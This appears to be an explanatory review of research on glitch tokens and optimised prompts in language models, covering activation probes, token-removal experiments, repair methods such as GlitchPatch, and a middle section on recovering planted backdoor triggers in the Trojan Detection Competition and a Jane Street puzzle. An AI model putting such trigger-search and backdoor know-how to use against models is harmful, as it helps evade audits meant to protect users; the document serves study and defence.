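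The same study tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes in its layers, can be used to tell optimised prompts from their originals. At each layer, Melamed and colleagues took the activations at the prompt's last token, selected the few that differed most on average between the two kinds of prompt, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier was highly accurate. Optimised prompts sometimes end in odd tokens such as "?).", so part of this accuracy could come from recognising the last token. Using only pairs of prompts with the same last token would rule this out.

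In a control test, the classifier did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from "random prompts". This is puzzling because the random prompts should have been easy to recognise if they were strings of random tokens.

The distinctive activations don't seem to explain why the optimised prompts work. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions, but in most layers it affected optimised and natural prompts about equally.

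### Which tokens matter

Melamed and colleagues also removed each token in turn and measured the change in KL divergence. In the prompt that begins with "Bee", removing the final full stop caused a change of 16.23, while removing "Bee", the next most influential token, caused a change of 2.75. Removing the full stop from the original sentence about Tom caused a slightly smaller change (14.80) than removing it from the "Bee" prompt.

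Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2025), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the role of each token in more detail. In their main experiment, they used 208 optimised prompts of ten tokens each on Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt made the model reproduce exactly the continuation it had generated for a Wikipedia passage. The continuations averaged 8.4 tokens. They repeated the main experiments on five other models.

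They first removed tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The share that could be shortened ranged from 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct to 86% for Pythia-12B. Across all the prompts, about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary, probably because the search has to fill ten positions even when fewer tokens would be enough.

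The last token could almost never be removed, and it often leads naturally into the continuation. For example, one prompt ends in "they", and the model continues "attack the body's own tissues." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training text. But pairs made up of a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token are about as common there as pairs in ordinary prose.

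Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. The average number of working replacements was 303, but the median was 15, so a few tokens can be replaced with almost anything, while most have few working replacements. These are often related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

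The order of the tokens also matters. Shuffling them gave continuations with an average BLEU score of 0.03. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised the score only to 0.06.

More than 99.5% of the original, natural passages could also be shortened by removing tokens without changing the continuation, and on average they lost 61% of their length. These models therefore seem to ignore many tokens and rely heavily on the last one when processing text in general.

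### Anomalous or merely uncommon

A rare token in an optimised prompt is not necessarily anomalous. Neither study reports whether its models can repeat the rare tokens, but several facts suggest that most of these tokens are just uncommon.

Pythia uses the same tokenizer and training collection as GPT-NeoX, in which Land and Bartolo confirmed only ten under-trained tokens, so such tokens are unlikely to explain 208 different prompts. The replacement experiment also shows that common tokens work in most positions. However, it changed one token at a time, so a prompt made entirely of common tokens might still fail.

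Garbled prompts also work on models with other tokenizers. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 garbled prompts made for Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Gemini Pro received the top rating for 75 prompts and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. A prompt that depended on a faulty entry in Vicuna's vocabulary would probably not transfer this well.

A tester can use three checks to determine whether a particular string's effect comes from one token or from the combination. The first is to run each token alone through the repetition templates used for single tokens. The second is to remove the token from the string and measure the loss again on inputs that the search didn't use. The third is to replace the token with a range of common tokens.

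| Token alone | Without the token | With common replacements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | effect disappears | effect disappears | a normal token that the combination needs |
| fails | effect remains | effect remains | an anomalous token with no role |
| fails | effect disappears | effect often remains | the position needs some token, but not a faulty one |
| fails | effect disappears | effect disappears | the fault may contribute |

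In the last case, the tester should also try equally rare tokens that pass the repetition test. If some of them preserve the effect, the fault isn't necessary for it. The third check needs more than one replacement. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a fixed marker for unknown words and found that this harmed optimised prompts more than natural ones, but the marker is unusual enough that it could disrupt the model by itself.

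Anomalous tokens also turn up by chance. Tang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B fails to repeat 9.1% of its vocabulary, so a string of ten random tokens has about a 61% chance of containing at least one such token. Finding one in an optimised string means little unless these tokens appear more often in optimised strings than in random ones.

### Finding a trigger, but not the planted one

A rigorous way to test these searches is to train a model to produce a certain output whenever the input contains a secret trigger, then have a searcher try to recover the trigger. The people who trained the model know the trigger, so they can check the searcher's answer.

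The 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used two Pythia models with 1,000 planted triggers each. There were 100 target outputs, and ten triggers led to each. Competitors received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the proposed triggers. The other, called recall, measured how closely those triggers matched the planted ones:

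recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y), summed over all y in Y

where Y is the set of planted triggers for one output, and the maximum is over the proposed triggers x.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that their GCG search found inputs that produced every target output in their own tests. But no team identified the planted triggers. No team's recall exceeded 17%, and random inputs scored about 14–16% because they share a few words with the triggers by chance. Maloyan and colleagues, who also competed, found the top recall comparable to that of randomly sampled sentences.

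The search selects strings only by their loss, so it can move away from a planted trigger to another string with a lower loss. Straznickas and colleagues showed this by starting GCG from planted triggers in the smaller model. It stayed at about 33% of them and moved away from the rest. In a practice version of the model, it stayed at only 5.5%. The organisers had trained the final models to resist standard searches, which may have made the planted triggers harder to find.

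Recent work has not removed this limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) revisits the competition and reports a best recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sampling. It questions whether reconstructing triggers is a reliable way to audit a model. It also suggests that the gap between producing the output and recovering the trigger grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future work.

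Reconstruction can still help detect that someone has altered a model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme that also covered image models, calls it quite effective in some settings, including more than half of the programme's datasets. It works best when the trigger is small and consistent, and has trouble when several triggers lead to the same output, as they did in the competition.

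A 2026 puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street produced a similar result. zxsimon and a friend concluded that the hidden output of the 7-billion-parameter practice model was the golden ratio spelled out in words. They then used GCG to find several inputs that produced it, including "Pi one" and a five-token string containing "trillion digit". These worked less well when placed before ordinary questions, so the pair ran the search again on a range of questions and found two strings that also worked on new questions.

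The pair found one long, mostly unreadable trigger for each of the three full-size models. When they searched one model for a trigger that would produce another model's suspected output, they did not reach similar losses, which suggests that the outputs are specific to each model. zxsimon remains unsure whether the triggers, or even the outputs, are the ones Jane Street planted.

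## What the found tokens do and why they fail

Besides failing a repetition test, a confirmed anomalous token can make a model misinterpret what a text is about. Tang and colleagues give the example of two strings that differ by one space. When asked about "fort awesome", which is split into ordinary tokens, the model described an icon library. When asked about "fortawesome", a single anomalous token, it described a game about building forts. The second answer is fluent, so a user who doesn't know the library might not notice the mistake.

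The model still got something from the token, since its answer was about forts. Models reproduce more of the string in some failures than in others. DeepSeek-V3, which turned "ennettuna" into "abcabcabcabc", also answered "saysay" when Fan and colleagues asked it to repeat "Azalera". When they asked it to spell "usztus", it answered "k-u-t-s-z-t-u-s", which ends in the right five letters. An embedding can apparently contain part of a token's spelling but not enough for the model to reproduce it.

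### Where these strings come from

Several of the tokens DeepSeek-V3 fails on look like pieces of non-English words. The token "usztus" is the end of the Hungarian "augusztus" (August), "ispiele" is the end of the German "Beispiele" (examples), and "ennettuna" is the end of Finnish words such as "asennettuna" (installed). These fragments are probably leftovers from merges, like "safeguar". "Azalera" is a complete word, Basque for "surface area", so it may instead be rare in the training text.

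"Fortawesome" probably has a different origin. Fort Awesome is the company behind the Font Awesome icon library, and its name is part of the library's package names. Code that loads the icons repeats the string, so it would appear often in the data used to build the tokenizer, even though few texts explain what it means.

The strings only suggest these origins. To confirm them, someone would have to count each string in the training text of both the tokenizer and the model.

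### Reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

The evidence is weaker for the newest closed models. Tang and colleagues cite two user reports, one for GPT-6 and one for Claude Opus 5, but neither is good evidence of a faulty vocabulary entry.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a LessWrong post, describes a short, unfinished phrase of ordinary words that led Claude to reply with text that seemed to come from someone else's conversation. The poster first suspected a leak of other users' prompts, but later concluded that the model was treating the phrase as an incomplete prompt and continuing it. When asked about the text, Claude consistently claimed that the user had written it, which fits this explanation.

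*What Claude Saw Below* describes the same behaviour. A post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things, whose author sent Opus 5 punctuation 649 times, relays a similar observation that a row of dashes seemed to make the model treat the user's message as unfinished. In these cases, the problem is how the model interprets the whole input, and there is no sign that Opus 5 has trouble repeating any of the tokens involved.

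The reference for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, and its title describes an infinite loop of repeated tokens. This symptom differs from failing to repeat a token, and ordinary text can also cause such loops.

There is better evidence that closed models in general have anomalous tokens. Tang and colleagues say in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (USENIX Security, August 2026) that they reported their findings to nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They also link anomalous tokens to unsafe outputs and find that these effects transfer between models.

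### Simple and complex tasks

Tang and colleagues' results for their repair method, GlitchPatch, give little reason to believe a withdrawn claim that anomalous tokens harm complex tasks more than simple ones. The researchers drew 2,000 anomalous tokens at random for each of five models and used them in three tasks. The table gives average accuracy before and after the repair.

| Task | Before | After | Gain in points |
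|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% | 25.6 |
| Copy a sentence that contains the token | 39.5% | 65.7% | 26.2 |
| Complete program code that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% | 15.7 |

Copying is arguably the simplest of these tasks, but it had the lowest accuracy before the repair and gained the most from it. The comparison is rough because the table doesn't include accuracy with ordinary tokens, which is needed to measure the harm to each task.

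Standard benchmarks gave similar results. Across ten models and four tests of knowledge, science, maths and programming, 489 questions contained a token that GlitchPatch could replace. Replacing it corrected five wrong answers and made two right ones wrong. An anomalous token in a difficult question therefore rarely affects the answer, probably because most answers don't depend on it.

About 29% of the sampled tokens caused no failure in any of the three tasks in the table. This is another reason to doubt the broad definition of failure.

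### Where the failure shows inside the model

Each layer of these models has two main parts. Attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In models such as Llama 2, the MLP computes

output = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ XW₂) W₃

where X is its input, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices of learned weights, σ is a curved function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The first factor is the gate, which controls how much of the second factor, the data, passes through.

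Zhang and colleagues compared these internal values for the 6,425 tokens that Llama-2-7B-chat failed to repeat with those for an equal number of normal tokens. When they reduced the MLP values to two dimensions, normal tokens formed a compact cloud while anomalous tokens were widely scattered. Attention weights also differed. In an example from Qwen-7B-Chat, they were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but between 0.8 and 1 for anomalous ones.

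Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to find where the two groups differ most. This is the smallest average distance one group's values must move to match the other's. For example, the values 0 and 1 are at distance 2 from the values 2 and 3. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the distance was largest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output.

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and examined the parts of each layer separately. The gap again grew in later layers and was much larger in the MLP's gate and data than in the attention outputs. They suggest that the MLP amplifies the difference between normal and anomalous tokens.

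The Wasserstein distance may grow partly because internal values often get larger in later layers. If a layer doubles every value in the example above, the distance rises from 2 to 4, although the groups are no easier to tell apart. Dividing the distance by the normal spread within each layer would give a fairer measure.

The prompts are identical except for the token, so every difference inside the model must start with that token's embedding, even if it looks small in the first layers. A large gap near the output doesn't mean that the failure begins there, because later layers prepare the answer and would differ between right and wrong answers whatever the cause.

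### Pushing internal values back to normal

Repairs give stronger evidence about causes because they show how the answers change when one part of the model is changed. GlitchProber detects anomalous tokens and then tries to repair them by changing MLP values while the model runs. It first looks for neurons (individual MLP values) that are above 1 for more than 99% of normal tokens, and for neurons that are not above 1 for any normal token in the sample.

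If an anomalous token makes the activation of a neuron of the first kind too low, the program adds a constant β to the activation. If the token makes the activation of a neuron of the second kind too high, the program divides it by a constant α. It makes these changes in layers 19 to 28 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Changing the layers closest to the output made the repair less effective, which is further evidence that the failure doesn't begin there.

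Zhang and colleagues report that this repaired 50.06% of anomalous tokens on average across five models, though Fan and colleagues give the figure as 50.08%. Using the same fixed α and β for every model repaired 36.79%. The unusual MLP values therefore seem to contribute to many of the wrong answers.

GlitchProber's repairs also suggest that the model can identify some of these strings from their embeddings. GlitchProber calculates α and β once and applies them to every token, so they contain no information about any particular string. If the model repeats "ennettuna" correctly after this correction, the information needed to identify the string must already have been in the token's embedding. Some of these repairs may have been easy, though, because Zhang and colleagues counted a token as anomalous after a single failed prompt. A small change could be enough to correct a token that had only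 just failed.

GlitchProber also has side effects. On Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 41.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 12.9% to 10.3% on a programming test. Fan and colleagues found a much larger drop in Yi-6B-Chat, where accuracy on school maths problems fell from 40.71% to 11.22%.

### Editing the embedding or training an adapter

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* introduces GlitchEdit, which repairs tokens by changing their embeddings without training. In the version that Tang and colleagues later used for comparison, GlitchEdit mixes the token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours. It tries different proportions and keeps the original embedding if no mixture works.

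GlitchEdit tests the embedding's role more directly than GlitchProber because it leaves the layers unchanged. If moving the embedding slightly towards those of normal tokens fixes the answer, its original position was at least part of the problem. The test is less clear in models that use one matrix for input and output, because the edit also changes the token's score as an output. Like GlitchProber's correction, the neighbours' embeddings add no specific information about the token's spelling, so the repair relies on what the model can already extract.

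Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner takes the opposite approach and teaches the model the right answers. It adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to the MLP's gate and data in the later layers. For each weight matrix W, the adapter computes

W′ = W + λ(a/r)AB

where A and B are narrow matrices that the program trains, r = 4 is their shared inner dimension and a = 4 is a scaling factor. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known anomalous token and 0 otherwise. The original weights never change.

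GlitchCleaner repaired an average of 86.88% of anomalous tokens across five models. But the training questions used the same tokens and prompt template as the test, so the model may have memorised the answers. In Llama-2-7B-chat, GlitchCleaner's adapter has ample capacity for this, with about 1.2 million trainable parameters, or nearly 290 for each of the 4,210 tokens it repaired. A test on tokens left out of training would show whether the adapter had learned a general correction.

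The result is therefore weak evidence about what caused the failures. It shows that changes to the later MLPs can compensate for a bad embedding, but a good enough memory could compensate for the fault wherever it lies.

The switch keeps the damage small. GlitchCleaner changed average accuracy on MMLU and on the maths problems by less than half a point. Training all of a model's weights on repetition questions does far more harm. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with 3,000 questions, Llama-2-7B-chat's MMLU accuracy fell to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

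### Deleting merge rules

A repair can also change how the tokenizer splits the text, without changing the model. The simplest way is to delete the merge rule that produces the anomalous token, so that the model receives its two parts instead. Tang and colleagues did this for every anomalous token in two models and then repeated the full scan.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
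| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Share anomalous before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Share anomalous after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

Llama-3.1-8B has almost five times as many normal tokens as anomalous ones, so even a low rate of damage to normal tokens outweighs the repairs. The deletion fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

The damage occurs because merges build on one another. In the toy tokenizer from the first section, "low" is made from "lo" and "w", so deleting the rule for "lo" also prevents the tokenizer from producing "low". Tang and colleagues found the same problem with "rastructure", an anomalous token in Qwen3.8-27B that the tokenizer needs as an intermediate step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". After the deletion, "Infrastructure" reached the model as three tokens and failed the test.

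Deleting the rules for the parts as well didn't consistently fix more tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of fixed tokens fell to 33.14% and then rose to 37.84% when the deletion went one level further. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose to 44.23% and then fell to 38.61%. The damage to normal tokens increased at every step in both models.

### Choosing a new split for each token

GlitchPatch avoids this damage by leaving the merge rules in place. The tokenizer splits the text as usual, and the program then replaces each known anomalous token with other tokens that spell the same string. It chooses the replacement in advance:

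1. Find sequences of normal tokens that produce the same string. "Rastructure" could become "ra" and "structure", for example, if both are normal tokens.
2. Rank the sequences by how often their tokens and neighbouring pairs fail a few preliminary tests, and keep the best eight.
3. Discard any sequence that fails one of three check prompts. Score the others on 12 more prompts.
4. Test the best-scoring sequence on four new prompts, and store it only if it passes them all.

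The score in step 3 is

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02D/8

where P is the number of the 12 prompts that the original token passed, F is the number of failures that the new split fixes, R is the number of passes that it breaks and D is the number of tokens that it adds. Suppose the original token passed five prompts, and a two-token split fixes six of the seven failures but breaks one pass. Then U = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.0025 ≈ 0.10, just above the required 0.05. Without the broken pass, U would be about 0.50. The formula strongly favours splits that preserve what already worked.

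Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of anomalous tokens. It broke no normal tokens because it is designed never to replace them. The stored replacements work for only one model and tokenizer, so developers have to rebuild them whenever either changes.

Some anomalous tokens cannot be replaced by any sequence of normal tokens. Qwen3.8-27B has 1,473 of these, or 5% of the total, and most are short units or single bytes. They account for 40% of the tokens that GlitchPatch failed to repair in that model.

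### What a successful split implies

The main change GlitchPatch makes is that the model no longer looks up the anomalous token's embedding. The model's weights and the text stay the same. If the answer then becomes correct, the model could handle the string, and the problem was how that embedding represented it.

The repetition test alone doesn't show whether the failure comes from the input or the output. When a string is split into several ordinary tokens, the model can copy them one by one without giving the anomalous entry a high score at the output. Splitting the string therefore bypasses that entry's rows in both the input and output matrices.

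Other results point more clearly to the input. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after an anomalous token. The repair didn't change these tokens, but the prediction error on them fell by 3.8% on average. The models didn't have to produce the anomalous token in this test, so the better predictions must come from reading its string in another form. The higher accuracy on questions about named things is similar evidence.

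An embedding with too little information would explain both results, but splitting a token does not always help. When Tang and colleagues replaced each anomalous token with the two parts from its last merge, without affecting other tokens, they fixed only 38% to 44% of the anomalous tokens in three models. Splitting into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even with no limit on length. The string itself, or an unfamiliar sequence of pieces, must cause some of the failures. "Infrastructure" also shows that splitting can cause a failure, because the model handled the word as one token but not as three.

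GlitchPatch's repair rate is higher partly because it tries several splits of each token. If each of eight splits independently had a 40% chance of working, at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 98%. Real splits of the same string are not independent, but in Qwen3.8-27B, choosing from eight splits still repaired 87.50% of tokens, while testing only the top-ranked split repaired 71.83%.

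GlitchPatch stored a replacement for 89.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's anomalous tokens, and nearly all of these also passed the final test, which used different wording, so the chosen splits were not just lucky in the selection tests. The 85.10% is therefore good evidence that most of these strings have some split that the model can handle, though not that an arbitrary split would work.

### Why the repair rates are not comparable

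Tang and colleagues also ran the three earlier repairs on their ten models. The results differ greatly from the published ones:

| Repair | What it changes | Published rate | Rate in Tang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | MLP values in later layers | 50.06% | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding | main result measures unsafe outputs | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | adapter in later MLPs | 86.88% | 70.73% |
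| GlitchPatch | how the string is split | 85.10% | 85.10% |

GlitchCleaner does 14 points worse than GlitchPatch in the shared test, although its published rate is slightly better. The published rates come from different models and cover different failures. The main results for GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner cover only repetition failures, while GlitchPatch's also include spelling and length failures.

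The definition of failure doesn't explain most of the gap. When Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures, the rates were 22.9% for GlitchProber, 56.1% for GlitchEdit, 68.3% for GlitchCleaner and 82.2% for GlitchPatch. The newer models, the prompt wording and the way Tang and colleagues set up the other programs are more likely explanations. GlitchCleaner may also have lost the advantage of a test that closely matched its training questions.

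Fan and colleagues' comparison of GlitchCleaner with GlitchProber has a different weakness. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's repair rates from the original paper, although they had found a different set of anomalous tokens. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Zhang and colleagues repaired 4,021 of 6,425 tokens with GlitchProber. Fan and colleagues list 2,968 of 4,743, which is the same 62.58% applied to their own total.

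Tang and colleagues' test is fairer because it applies all four methods to the same tokens. But they designed GlitchPatch, and several of them also designed GlitchEdit, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

Such a test could also help identify the cause if it reported results separately for tokens with short embeddings and tokens with embeddings of ordinary length, in models with separate input and output matrices. GlitchProber and GlitchEdit add no information about a token's spelling, so they should rarely repair an untrained embedding. GlitchPatch supplies the spelling through other tokens, so it should work about equally well for both groups. If GlitchProber and GlitchEdit worked as well on the shortest embeddings as on ordinary ones, the shortest embeddings would have to contain more information than their length suggests.
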